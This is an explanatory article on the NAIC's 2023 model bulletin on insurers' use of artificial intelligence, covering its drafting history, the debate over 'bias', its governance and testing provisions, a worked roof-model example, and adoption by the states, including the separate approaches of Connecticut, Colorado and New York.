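# The NAIC model bulletin on insurers' use of artificial intelligence

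## How state insurance regulators came to write an AI bulletin

The NAIC model bulletin is a template notice on how US insurers should govern their use of artificial intelligence (AI). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their work, adopted it on 4 December 2023. It takes effect only in states whose insurance departments issue it, and roughly half the states have done so.

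### State regulation, model laws and model bulletins

The states do most insurance regulation in the United States. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 left the regulation and taxation of insurance to them. Under the Act, a federal statute overrides a state's insurance law only if the statute is specifically about insurance. Each state therefore has its own insurance code and department, whose head licenses insurers and examines how they treat their customers.

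The chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the NAIC. The NAIC (2023) describes its work as setting standards, conducting peer reviews and coordinating oversight in a press release on the bulletin. It can draft a common text for each member to decide whether to adopt, but it has no power to order insurers to do anything.

NAIC model texts include model laws and model bulletins. A model law is a template statute that binds nobody until a state legislature enacts it, and legislators can amend or ignore it. A state's insurance commissioner can issue a model bulletin without legislation, using the department's existing authority to state publicly how it interprets laws already in force. The bulletin creates no new law, so an insurer that disregards it faces a penalty only if it has also broken one of the underlying statutes.

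A bulletin is also faster to adopt than a model law. The NAIC's drafters started on the AI bulletin in 2023 and finished that December, and Alaska adopted it on 1 February 2024 (Cole, Fier and Marzen, *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, 2026). In the same months, another NAIC group was writing a model law on consumer privacy. The group received so many comments that it postponed committee approval until the autumn of 2024 (Sidley, *Regulatory Update*, 2024). After that, every state legislature would still have had to act on the model law.

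### What insurers use AI for

Insurers use AI in selling policies, setting prices, deciding whom to cover, paying claims and looking for fraud. Cole and colleagues give examples from each line of business. Car insurers use it to evaluate images of damage and work out settlement amounts. Home insurers use it most often in subrogation, which means recovering the cost of a claim from whoever caused the loss. Life insurers use it, or plan to use it, to sort applicants into risk classes and issue policies faster. Cole and colleagues also describe the resulting lawsuits. In one, plaintiffs allege that State Farm's claims-handling algorithms produced racial disparities. Another, against Cigna, followed a report that the company used an algorithm to reject health claims without a physician's review.

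Since 2021, groups of states have surveyed insurers in four lines of business, using a common NAIC questionnaire for each line. The last column shows how many companies were using AI, planning to use it, or exploring it.

| Line | When | States | Which insurers | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 2021 | 9 | More than $75 million in auto premiums | 193 | 88% |
| Home | 2023 | 10 | At least $50 million in home premiums | 194 | 70% |
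| Life | May–June 2023 | 14 | More than $250 million in premiums on individual policies, or term cover on more than 10,000 lives, or selected technology start-ups | 161 | 58% |
| Health | November 2024–January 2025 | 16 | More than $250 million in premiums nationally, or a large local market share | 93 | 92% |

These are mostly large companies, so the shares may not hold for small ones. The four figures are also not directly comparable. Pennsylvania's commissioner, who reported the health results, points out in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) that the life and health surveys counted generalized linear models as AI, while the auto and home surveys did not. These are fairly simple statistical formulas that actuaries have long used to set prices. The health figure is therefore somewhat inflated relative to the auto figure, and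 life insurers trailed even under the wider definition. The NAIC's announcement of the survey (2025) gives a lower health figure, 84%, as the share already using AI, whereas Cole and colleagues apply 84% to all insurers using, planning to use or exploring AI.

Regulators received the auto, home and life results before they adopted the bulletin. Home insurers gave waiting for regulatory guidance as one reason for not using AI. Kevin Gaffney, then Vermont's commissioner, presented the life results on 1 December 2023, the day the committee voted on the bulletin. He said regulators could realistically hope only to stay "in the rearview mirror of industry" (Hilton, 2023, *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*).

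### The 2020 Principles

By then the NAIC had set out in general terms what it wanted from insurers. On 14 August 2020 it adopted its Principles of Artificial Intelligence, which a dedicated working group had spent about a year developing. The group started from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's principles, which 42 countries had accepted, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC officially adopts artificial intelligence principles* (2020).

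Carrier Management (2021) lists the five principles under the acronym FACTS. AI should be fair and ethical, which includes avoiding and correcting unintended discrimination. Those who build or use it should be accountable for what it does and have the knowledge and resources to comply with insurance law. They should be transparent with regulators and consumers, and their systems should be secure, safe and robust.

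The most pointed passage was about proxy discrimination, in which seemingly neutral data, such as a postcode, stands in for a protected trait such as race. Insurers were to take "proactive steps" against it. Faegre Drinker's *NAIC Adopts Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that Ray Farmer of South Carolina, then the NAIC's president, connected this with the association's wider work on race. The vote was unanimous, perhaps partly because the principles were, according to Simpson Thacher's *NAIC Adopts Guiding Principles On Insurers’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), non-binding "aspirational guideposts".

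### The drafting, from spring to December 2023

The bulletin began in the NAIC's Collaboration Forum on Algorithmic Bias. JD Supra (2023) reports that the forum was drafting an interpretive bulletin in the spring of 2023 and that the NAIC expected to publish a first version by early summer. The forum reported to the fifteen-member Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee, usually called the H Committee. Kathleen Birrane, Maryland's insurance commissioner, chaired the committee, with Michael Conway of Colorado and Doug Ommen of Iowa as co-vice chairs. By May 2025, Barbara Richardson of Arizona was chair.

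The committee published its first draft for public comment on 17 July 2023. It discussed the text in Seattle in August, where it made clear that it was not yet considering a model rule, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Considers Use of and Reliance on Third-Party AI Systems*. Comments closed on 5 September. The committee published a second draft on 13 October, with comments due by 6 November, and heard objections to it online on 16 November. After one more revision, the committee approved the bulletin in Orlando on 1 December, and the full membership approved it on 4 December.

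The mix of written commenters changed between the two drafts. The NAIC (2023) list of comments on the July draft includes the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer advocacy group, as well as two sets of consumer representatives and the American Medical Association. Of the thirteen letters the NAIC (2023) lists for the October draft, eleven came from insurers, their trade associations and other companies in the industry, and two came from state insurance departments. None came from a consumer group, though consumer advocates spoke again in Orlando.

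### What changed between the drafts

The NAIC (2023) published its October draft with a marked-up comparison to the July text, which can be read alongside the version the NAIC (2023) adopted in December. The most visible change is to the title. The July title was "Use of Algorithms, Predictive Models, and Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers", and the December version dropped algorithms and predictive models from it. Law firms, reporters and academics kept using the longer title for the same document after its adoption.

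The bulletin's central request became firmer between drafts. The July draft "encouraged" insurers to keep a written program for the responsible use of AI, and examiners might ask an insurer for any decision not to have one. In the adopted text, every insurer is "expected" to have the program, and the reference to deciding against it is gone. The October draft also added a guideline that insurers should tell affected consumers that AI is in use and give them suitable information about it. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) wanted the second half of that guideline removed, and America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP) wanted all of it removed, but the committee kept the full guideline.

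Elsewhere, the December text eased expectations for insurers. The July draft called for the board of directors, or one of its committees, to adopt the AI program. The December text drops that step and makes senior managers responsible for the program. They are accountable to the board, so directors still oversee the program but need not vote on it.

The passage on contracts with outside suppliers lost more. In July the drafters wanted insurers to write four terms into these contracts:

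- the supplier would keep an AI program of the standard expected of the insurer itself;
- the insurer could audit the supplier;
- the insurer would receive qualified auditors' reports confirming that the supplier met the standards;
- the supplier would cooperate with regulatory inquiries, including directly with the insurer's regulators.

The first term disappeared. The two on audits became a choice between audit rights and audit reports, the duty to cooperate is now owed to the insurer, and the remaining terms apply only "where appropriate and available". ACLI objected that some suppliers might refuse to give insurers details they regarded as proprietary, and a group of smaller life insurers told the committee that its members had less bargaining power with suppliers than large companies do. The regulators seem to have considered the problem unsolved, because on the day of the committee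 vote Birrane announced a new task force for 2024 on the regulation of third-party systems.

The definitions changed most. In July "AI Systems" was an umbrella term for all AI and big-data resources. From October it meant a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations, content or other output influencing decisions. The NAIC says it made this and similar revisions to align with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body whose AI risk framework many companies already follow. The October draft also defined an "Adverse Consumer Outcome" as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards, and made preventing such outcomes the purpose of an insurer's program. ACLI asked the committee to exempt traditional actuarial models from the definition of AI Systems, but the committee did not. ACLI did persuade it to drop the definitions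 of "Big Data" and "Model Risk" because the terms appeared nowhere else in the text. ACLI also wanted the definition of "bias" removed.

### The dispute over "bias"

In most states, a car insurer may charge a 19-year-old more than a 45-year-old because it expects the younger driver to cost more. The law forbids *unfair* discrimination, which is roughly a difference in treatment without a justification the law accepts, such as expected cost. The NAIC (2023) draft of 13 October, however, defined bias as "differential treatment that results in favored or unfavored treatment" of a person, a group or an attribute, which, read literally, includes charging the 19-year-old more.

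Trade associations objected to the definition of bias at the November hearing, according to the minutes, NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Virtual Meeting* (2023). Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) argued that insurers told to mitigate bias so defined could no longer classify customers by legally permitted risk factors. ACLI and AHIP wanted the term "unfair discrimination" instead, which the NAIC's model act on unfair trade practices already defines. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected to the new language on testing. The July draft had stated that insurers and regulators often lack the demographic data to test directly for discrimination. The October draft removed that statement and encouraged testing, although the association pointed out that the data were no easier to get.

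The committee then deleted the definition of "bias" because, as Sidley explains, industry objected to a term that no legislature had enacted. The word stayed in five places, undefined. On 1 December Klarkowski argued that insurers were still expected to test for bias and minimize it, a standard "not tethered" to the statutes on which the bulletin rests. Hilton (2023) describes the debate in *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over ‘bias’*. Birny Birnbaum, a consumer advocate at the Center for Economic Justice, proposed using "unfair discrimination" in all five places, much the same wording that the life and health insurers wanted. Ommen preferred to remove "bias" because regulators did not agree on what it was. A third option was to write "statistical bias", according to Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Fall 2023 National Meeting Highlights* (2023). In ordinary technical use,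 that means a systematic error, as when a model's estimates are consistently too high.

The committee made no changes, to avoid delaying guidance that the states were waiting for. Iowa abstained. According to AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* (2023), Birrane defended the wording at the final vote, telling members that the committee had worked with the NAIC's actuaries to be precise about its terms and saw no need for a new definition.

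The adopted text gives that position some support. In it, regulators encourage testing models for "errors and bias" and, separately, testing the resulting decisions for potential unfair discrimination. "Bias analysis and minimization" appears in a list of data practices, beside data quality and integrity. In both passages, bias can be read as a technical fault in data or models, and unfair discrimination as the legal wrong it may lead to. Birnbaum's substitution would have put unfair discrimination into the first passage twice. Still, the text does not require the technical reading, and NAMIC's worry that an examiner might take the word more broadly was reasonable.

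Peter Kochenburger, a visiting law professor at Southern University, complained that more than three years after the 2020 Principles, regulators were "still no closer" to specific requirements that would protect consumers.

In the health survey a year later, 63 of the 84 insurers that answered the question told regulators they tested their algorithms' outcomes for bias. Demographic data was still scarce, and 32 of 84 used statistical methods to infer protected traits. Humphreys reports that the method they mentioned most often estimates a person's race from first name, surname and address.

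## What the bulletin asks of insurers

The bulletin the NAIC adopted is nine pages long and has four sections: legal authority, definitions, guidance on governing AI, and the records examiners may request. Each state insurance department that issues it addresses it to every insurer licensed in the state, including those based elsewhere. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *NAIC Model Bulletin on Use of AI by Insurers* (2023), many multi-state insurers would therefore be subject to it regardless of how many states issued it. It does not apply to surplus lines insurers, which cover hard-to-place risks without a license in the state.

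Regulators settled much of the design before drafting began. In December 2022 Birrane told the H Committee that members wanted a principles-based bulletin focused on governance and outside standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also preferred to hold insurers responsible for their suppliers' data and models instead of regulating the suppliers. The Center for Economic Justice quoted the minutes of that meeting in its letter on the July draft and complained that nobody outside the NAIC had been able to comment on the approach before regulators chose it.

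### The five laws behind it

Section 1 rests the bulletin on five NAIC model laws. Each state replaces the model's name with a citation to its own version.

| Model law | Subject | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Trade Practices Act | Unfair competition, deception and other unfair practices | The general prohibition that AI-supported decisions must respect |
| Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act | How insurers investigate and settle claims | The standard for AI used in claims |
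| Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Act | Insurers' reports to regulators on how they govern themselves | A duty to report on governance of AI that affects consumers |
| Property and Casualty Model Rating Law | Rates, which must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory | The standard for prices, whatever method produced them |
| Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law | Inquiries ranging from market analysis to targeted examinations | The framework for investigating an insurer's AI |

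The rating law covers only property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies. The bulletin names no equivalent law for life or health premiums, so for those it relies mainly on the law on trade practices.

According to Sidley, the committee saw AI as a tool insurers use to do things the law already regulates. An insurer therefore cannot excuse an unlawful decision on the grounds that a model made it.

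### Four definitions

The final bulletin defines an AI System as a machine-based system whose output influences decisions. The system does not have to learn from data or act without a person. The bulletin defines a Predictive Model as the mining of historic data, "using algorithms and/or machine learning", to find patterns and predict outcomes that can support decisions. A conventional pricing formula seems to qualify as a Predictive Model, since algorithms alone are enough, and it would then fall under several documentation guidelines that apply to Predictive Models in particular.

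In a November 2023 letter that the NAIC published, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) warned that the draft bulletin's definition of "Artificial Intelligence" was too broad and could cover calculators and spreadsheets. It asked the committee to limit the term to applications built with statistical or machine learning, but the committee adopted the definition unchanged.

The program targets Adverse Consumer Outcomes, which are harms to consumers that violate insurance standards. It therefore does not cover harm that the law permits, such as when a homeowner lawfully loses coverage.

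The Center for Economic Justice had proposed a much broader term in September, covering any result worse than the best one available to any consumer in the same transaction. APCIA instead wanted the committee to delete the term or limit it to actual losses from a violation, so that nobody could treat a justifiably higher premium as an adverse outcome. A bulletin cannot create new law, so the committee had little choice about what counts as a violation. But it could have used a broader term to decide when consumers should receive an explanation, as the Center intended.

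The bulletin defines the Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers as the severity of the "adverse economic impact" that such an outcome might have. This definition suits a car premium better than a refused medical treatment, where the worst damage may be to the patient's health. Consumer representatives working on health insurance had told the committee that minor faults in health care systems can have irreparable consequences. The bulletin partly accounts for this, because insurers must also consider the type of harm and the nature of the decision. But it defines only economic harm, and an insurer that measured nothing else could cite that definition as justification.

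### The AIS Program

Section 3 describes what an insurer's written program, which the bulletin calls an AIS Program, should include. The program should cover governance, risk controls and internal audit at every stage from product design and marketing to claims and fraud detection. It should also cover each system from design to retirement. An insurer may build the program into its existing risk management or use a framework such as NIST's.

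The insurer should make senior managers responsible for the program and consider setting up committees that bring together actuaries, data scientists, lawyers, and underwriting and claims staff. It should also consider how to keep decision-makers independent at successive stages, who should be told about problems, and how to train staff.

How strict the controls need to be depends on the insurer's own assessment of the risk to consumers. Five factors go into it:

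- the nature of the decision;
- the type and degree of potential harm;
- how far humans take part in the final decision;
- how transparent and explainable the outcome is to the consumer;
- how much the insurer relies on outside data and models.

The Center for Economic Justice considered this self-assessment a serious flaw. It wanted regulators to classify every consumer-facing system as high risk, including those used in marketing, since a marketing algorithm could withhold products from people on the basis of race. Under the bulletin, an examiner can check an insurer's self-assessment by asking how it matched its controls to the risk, but this happens only when a department investigates, and there is no common scale for comparing insurers' ratings. The Center also doubted that departments had the staff or skills to examine each insurer's individual approach.

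**Notice to consumers.** Under the guideline on telling consumers about AI, how much they should be told depends on the stage of the insurance process. APCIA complained that insurers could not tell whether they had to disclose every AI-supported decision. Cole and colleagues also find little direction in the guideline, and suggest that regulators supply model wording for disclosures and for notices of adverse decisions. In September, Colorado's insurance division had asked that insurers be ready to explain to consumers the reasons for a decision. The adopted guideline does not include this, and it gives consumers no procedure for correcting wrong data.

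Under the bulletin, insurers should keep an inventory of their Predictive Models, describe each model's purpose, and document its development and use in detail. They should also track where their data came from, whether it is current and whether it suits the task. APCIA called this a substantial project for any company and asked what regulators would do with so much documentation. Consumer representatives wanted the text to specify how long insurers must keep records, with a minimum well beyond a model's last use. The adopted guideline mentions retention but sets no period.

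Validation means checking that a model works on cases it has not seen. The bulletin's two examples are comparing the model's performance on unseen data during development with its performance after launch, and measuring its performance against expert review. Insurers should also assess model drift, the decline in performance that occurs when the world no longer resembles the training data. For instance, a model trained on photographs of asphalt roofs may do worse as more homes install solar panels. The bulletin does not specify how often to test or what error rate is acceptable. Cole and colleagues recommend adding a testing frequency, such as quarterly or annually, and baseline tests for fairness, accuracy and drift.

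### Testing for discrimination

The bulletin encourages insurers to test for bias and unfair discrimination, but it does not prescribe a method or a threshold at which a result becomes unacceptable. The Center for Economic Justice argued that governance is worth little unless someone measures its results. It drew a comparison with solvency rules, under which regulators set a common measure of risk and capital rather than letting each insurer devise its own.

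Its alternative bulletin shows what a prescribed test could look like. An insurer would start with a statistical model of the outcome:

y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + e

Here y is the outcome, such as a claim payment, and each X is a piece of data about the customer. b₀ is a constant, each other b is the weight the model gives to the matching X, and e is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The insurer would then add a term for a protected characteristic, b₄C, and run the analysis again. If one of the original weights shrank sharply, that piece of data had largely been standing in for the characteristic. The Center set the limit at a 75% drop, so a factor whose weight fell from 0.40 to 0.10 would count as a proxy and the insurer could not use it. If the protected characteristic explained 75% or more of the outcome, the insurer would have to drop the whole system.

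Some regulators also wanted firmer language. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Regulators, Groups Fight Over AI Rule Fit* (2023), two senior officials at New York's Department of Financial Services supported specific tests such as adverse impact ratios, which compare how often different groups receive a favorable result. Colorado wanted the bulletin to use the word "expect" when discussing testing. In its letter, Colorado's insurance division said it had inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses in life insurance applications, and that the life insurance industry had acknowledged that the method was valid.

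The industry replied that reliable demographic data remained scarce. Colorado's experience weakens that objection, at least for life insurance, but it does not settle which threshold would be right. Birrane later gave a different reason, telling Hilton (2025) in *Switching Sides* that regulators fundamentally disagreed about proxy discrimination and would not have adopted a bulletin that addressed it. She called the result a consensus document, "not the last word, just the next word". Birnbaum, the Center's director, replied that the bulletin's key message was "obey the law" and that it gave insurers no guidance on how to do so.

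Birnbaum's criticism is fair on discrimination testing but goes too far as a description of the whole bulletin. The term "proxy discrimination" does not appear in the bulletin, although insurers are supposed to take guidance from the 2020 Principles, which do address it. The bulletin has more substance on governance. Other consumer representatives, who also criticized the July draft, thought its documentation standards and its treatment of outside suppliers should ultimately benefit consumers.

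### Data and models from outside suppliers

Insurers often buy data and models from other companies, and the program should cover these too. Before using a supplier's product, an insurer should investigate it closely enough to ensure that the resulting decisions will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. Insurers are expected to include contract terms on audits and cooperation only where these are available, and the last revision weakened the guideline on using them. Under the October draft, insurers were expected to perform audits or similar checks. The final version refers instead to performing "contractual rights", so it covers audits only if the insurer obtained audit rights.

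The bulletin places no direct duty on suppliers. APCIA thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that suppliers would give insurers enough access to their proprietary models to ensure anything. It proposed protecting insurers whose suppliers attest that they follow a recognized framework such as NIST's. ACLI wanted suppliers to be able to send confidential material directly to the regulator. The committee added neither provision.

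Cole and colleagues report that in the NAIC's surveys, about 16% of home insurers and 12% of health insurers said they used outside data or models under contracts that limited disclosure to regulators. The figure for life insurers was 2% to 4%, depending on the use. The questions differed somewhat between surveys, so the comparison is rough.

Regulators can still hold the insurer liable for the decision, which gives it a reason to bargain hard or choose another supplier. Small companies are less able to do either because they more often depend on outside systems. Day Pitney's *NAIC Adopts Revised Model Bulletin on AI* (2023) adds that the wording leaves states considerable leeway, so one department could set strict requirements for supplier contracts while another accepted more general oversight.

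The Center for Economic Justice suggested encouraging suppliers to become licensed "advisory organizations", a category that already exists in insurance law. Suppliers would file their algorithms with the department for approval, and a single review could then cover every insurer that bought the product.

### What an examiner may request

Section 4 warns insurers that they can expect questions about their AI whether or not they have a written program. An examiner may ask for:

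- the AIS Program, evidence that the insurer adopted it, and details of any AI it leaves out;
- policies, training materials and records of the committees that oversee AI;
- inventories of Predictive Models, and of AI Systems whose decisions could lead to Adverse Consumer Outcomes;
- for a particular model, the source and quality of its data, the measurements and thresholds the insurer used, and proof that staff followed the program;
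- records of validation, testing and audits, including checks for drift;
- for a supplier's product, the insurer's investigation of the supplier, the contract, any audits, and the validation records.

The list is not exhaustive, and a department may bring in outside specialists. ACLI asked for an explicit promise of confidentiality in Section 4, but the adopted section contains none. The bulletin's guidance on governance does recognize that insurers must be able to protect trade secrets.

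The bulletin closes by allowing insurers to show compliance with the law through "alternative means", including practices it does not describe. Its stated goal is to tell insurers what the department expects without prescribing particular practices or documents. An insurer could therefore organize its controls quite differently and justify them by their results.

The clause gives flexibility but little certainty. APCIA had pointed out that the draft did not specify what would demonstrate compliance. It asked for a safe harbor guaranteeing that insurers making good-faith efforts would not be in violation, and for six months to a year to prepare. The adopted text includes neither. Regulators faced a similar difficulty: after the adoption, Dorothy Andrews, an actuary and data scientist at the NAIC, opened a discussion of which parts of an insurer's operation regulators could measure for compliance,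 according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. The NAIC's later examination questionnaire builds on the Section 4 list.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a home insurer buys a model that rates roof condition from aerial photographs and runs it on 20,000 policies. The model flags 600 of them (3%) for non-renewal, meaning the insurer would not offer those customers another term. Staff recheck a random sample of 100 flags and find 8 wrong. In some cases the model mistook a shadow for damage, and in others the photograph predated the current roof.

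If the remaining flags are wrong at the same rate, about 48 households (8% of 600) would lose their coverage by mistake. Because the sample was only 100, the true number could plausibly be from about 25 to 90.

Most of the five factors point toward strict controls. Losing home insurance can be costly, a vendor supplies the model, and a homeowner cannot easily see why the model flagged the roof. The remaining factor, human involvement, depends on whether anyone looks at the photograph before the insurer sends the letter.

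The insurer should therefore have listed the model in its program's inventory, with a stated purpose and a senior manager accountable for its use. Before buying, staff should have asked the vendor how old the photographs were and how the model performed on local roofs, and sought audit rights or audit reports. They should have set a maximum error rate in writing, then run the 100-flag check before sending any letters. The bulletin does not set that rate, so the insurer has to choose one and be ready to defend it. Reviewing the other 500 flags by hand would probably turn up about 40 more mistakes. The insurer should also have specified in its program who could halt the non-renewals, and it should have notified homeowners that AI was in use.

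An examiner would ask for the inventory entry, the risk assessment, the vendor contract and the results of the 100-flag check. The most revealing record might be the one showing what managers did after learning of the 8 errors. If they sent all 600 letters anyway, even a well-written program would be poor evidence of compliance.

It is less clear whether the 48 mistakes are Adverse Consumer Outcomes. According to Section 3, existing standards require at a minimum that decisions not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", and a non-renewal based on a misread photograph is inaccurate. But the department would still need a state law to enforce. Of the laws in Section 1, the one on unfair trade practices is the most likely basis, because no one has filed a claim and the dispute is not about a rate. Any separate state rule on non-renewals would also be a likely basis.

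The check also doesn't show whether the model discriminates. Suppose that 4,000 of the homes are in mostly Black neighborhoods and the model flags 200 of them, or 5%, while it flags 400 of the other 16,000, or 2.5%. Homes in the first group are then twice as likely to lose coverage. But the adverse impact ratio for renewals is 0.97 (95% divided by 97.5%), which looks close to equal treatment. Neither figure accounts for the condition of the roofs. The insurer could report either one as its test for unfair discrimination, because the bulletin lets insurers choose the measure.

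## What the states did with the bulletin

As of 1 May 2026, the NAIC (2026) listed 24 states and the District of Columbia as having adopted the bulletin. Twenty-one of these jurisdictions adopted it in 2024 and four in 2025, and no others did in the first four months of 2026.

| Year | Adopted by, in order of date |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Alaska, New Hampshire, Nevada, Connecticut, Vermont, Illinois, Rhode Island, Pennsylvania, Kentucky, Maryland, Washington, District of Columbia, Nebraska, Virginia, Arkansas, Michigan, West Virginia, Iowa, Oklahoma, Massachusetts, North Carolina |
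| 2025 | Delaware, New Jersey, Wisconsin, Hawaii |

Eleven states had acted on the model bulletin by the end of April 2024, less than five months after the NAIC's vote. Most departments issued a bulletin, but Washington issued a technical assistance advisory, Virginia an administrative letter and Hawaii a commissioner's memorandum. Iowa, which had abstained when the committee voted, adopted the text in November 2024.

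The NAIC cautions on its map that it has not determined whether each state's version contains every element of the model. The count therefore shows how many departments have acted on the subject, whether they copied the model's text or rewrote parts of it.

California, Texas, Florida and New York, the four most populous states and home to about a third of Americans, have not adopted the bulletin. Neither have Ohio and Georgia. The NAIC lists California, Texas, New York and Colorado separately, as states with their own insurance rules or guidance on the topic. Florida, Ohio and Georgia are in neither group, although Florida is one of 12 states piloting the NAIC's examination questionnaire, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *AI Governance Expectations on the Rise for Insurers Amid New Regulatory Activity* (2026). Insurance law still applies to AI-supported decisions in those three states,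 but their insurance departments have not adopted a version of the bulletin to explain what governance they expect from insurers.

### Connecticut: the bulletin with a yearly certification

Connecticut's version, Bulletin MC-25, is dated 26 February 2024 and replaced a 2022 notice on big data and discriminatory practices. Andrew Mais, then the state's commissioner, announced it in a press release with a headline about leading the way in AI regulation (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024). In *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI*, Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera (2024) described the bulletin as largely the NAIC's text "with a few Connecticut twists".

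The main change in the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) is that every domestic insurer, meaning one based in the state, had to complete an AI certification by 1 September 2024 and must do so every year afterwards. Day Pitney called this a notable departure from the NAIC's text, though the 2022 notice also came with a certification.

The certification also changes how the bulletin's "alternative means" clause works. A Connecticut insurer that relies on practices the bulletin does not describe must explain them in the certification, so the department learns which companies use such practices without first having to examine the companies.

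Insurers based elsewhere that do business in Connecticut are expected to have an AI program, but they do not have to certify. This exemption matters less than it would in most small states, because Travelers, The Hartford and Cigna are all based in Connecticut. A weakness is that the bulletin sets no test that an insurer must pass before certifying, so two companies could complete the form using very different evidence.

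The department also rewrote several passages of the model:

- An insurer's program "should specifically address" testing for bias and unfair discrimination, which the NAIC merely encourages.
- Connecticut removed the word "economic" from the definition of potential harm, so damage to a patient's health can count. But it tied the definition to unfair or deceptive practices.
- The list of rating laws includes statutes on life and health insurance, which the NAIC's list lacks.
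- The NAIC's minimum standard, which rules out inaccurate and arbitrary decisions, is gone. Connecticut instead refers to unfair and deceptive practices, and to rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

The last change could affect a homeowner who loses coverage because a model misread a photograph of the roof. Under the NAIC's wording, the inaccuracy itself is a reason to object. In Connecticut, the department would have to show that the non-renewal was an unfair or deceptive practice or broke another state rule.

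Connecticut has proposed going further on testing. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on 4 December that insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. MC-25 already covers retesting "as necessary" and controls on automation, but it does not specifically call for such mechanisms. This requirement seems to be aimed at AI that carries out tasks itself rather than models that only produce a score for an employee to use.

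The proposal does not yet bind insurers, and its effect would depend on its legal form. A revised bulletin would still rest on existing statutes, as MC-25 does, but a formal regulation could make the testing itself a legal duty.

Josh Hershman, whom the state Senate confirmed as commissioner in April 2026, had discussed AI in July in *Break Some Dishes* (2026), a podcast episode from the insurance technology company Zinnia. He favored sorting AI by its effect on consumers, as the European Union does. He said insurers should move quickly on internal uses such as billing systems and cautiously where AI approves or denies claims. But he argued that they needed to deploy AI "in the very short term" to keep insurance available and affordable, even at some risk of regulatory trouble or lawsuits.

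In its summary of the episode, Zinnia adds that the ambiguous word "testing" in the NAIC bulletin is keeping insurers from moving ahead. If that is right, a more specific rule might speed up adoption as well as protect consumers. However, Zinnia sells technology to insurers, so it has an interest in faster adoption.

### Colorado: a statute and a regulation

Colorado had already taken a different legal route in 2021, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 21-169. The law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms and predictive models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate based on characteristics including race, ethnicity, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and gender identity. Outside data is information, such as credit scores, purchasing habits or social media activity, that supplements or replaces traditional insurance factors.

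The statute defines unfair discrimination by its results. The use of data or a model meets this definition if the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic. The outcome must also go beyond what the underlying insurance purpose, such as predicting losses, can reasonably explain. The definition covers much of what regulators call proxy discrimination.

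The legislature left the details to the insurance commissioner, who was to write rules for one type of insurance at a time. Regulation 10-1-1, on governance and risk management, took effect on 13 November 2023, three weeks before the NAIC adopted its bulletin. It originally covered only life insurers, but amendments that took effect on 15 October 2025 extended it to private passenger auto insurance and health benefit plans. It still does not cover home insurance.

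Much of the regulation resembles the bulletin. An insurer must keep an inventory of its outside data and models, monitor them for drift, document how it handles consumer complaints about them, train staff, and have a process for choosing and overseeing suppliers. The board or one of its committees must oversee the framework. Unlike the bulletin's guidelines, these are legal duties, so the state can act against an insurer that lacks the framework even if no one has shown that a consumer was harmed.

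Colorado also requires insurers that use outside data or models covered by the regulation to report on their compliance every year. Insurers that use neither must attest to that. The state can therefore monitor the industry from year to year without examining each company.

The regulation requires insurers to document how they test for unfair discrimination, what they find and what they do about it. It sets no numerical limit, but Colorado's insurance division proposed one for life insurance in a draft rule in September 2023. Insurers would infer applicants' race or ethnicity from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums across groups. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums for the same amount of cover, would trigger further tests to find which data caused it. For example, if an insurer approved 90% of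 white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, the six-point gap would be large enough.

JD Supra expected in early 2024 that Colorado would adopt further regulations requiring insurers to test. The NAIC's May 2026 list includes the governance rule and its amendments but no separate testing rule. Although Colorado has the strongest legal basis of any state, agreeing on a numerical standard for testing appears to have been harder there than agreeing on governance.

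### New York: a test without a new law

Officials at New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed for specific tests in the NAIC bulletin. The department put them into its own guidance, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued on 11 July 2024. Like a bulletin, a circular letter creates no new law. This one is narrower than the NAIC bulletin because it covers only underwriting and pricing, not other uses such as paying claims.

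An insurer should first be able to show that its outside data and AI systems are actuarially sound. There should be a statistically significant and rational relationship between the information it uses and the risk it insures. Nor should the data or model be based on a protected characteristic. The insurer should then assess its underwriting or pricing for unfair discrimination in three steps:

1. It checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated customers. If it finds none, the assessment can end there.
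2. If there is such an effect, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Without one, it should change how it uses the data or model.
3. If there is an explanation, the insurer searches for a less discriminatory method that would still reasonably meet its business needs, and should switch if it finds one.

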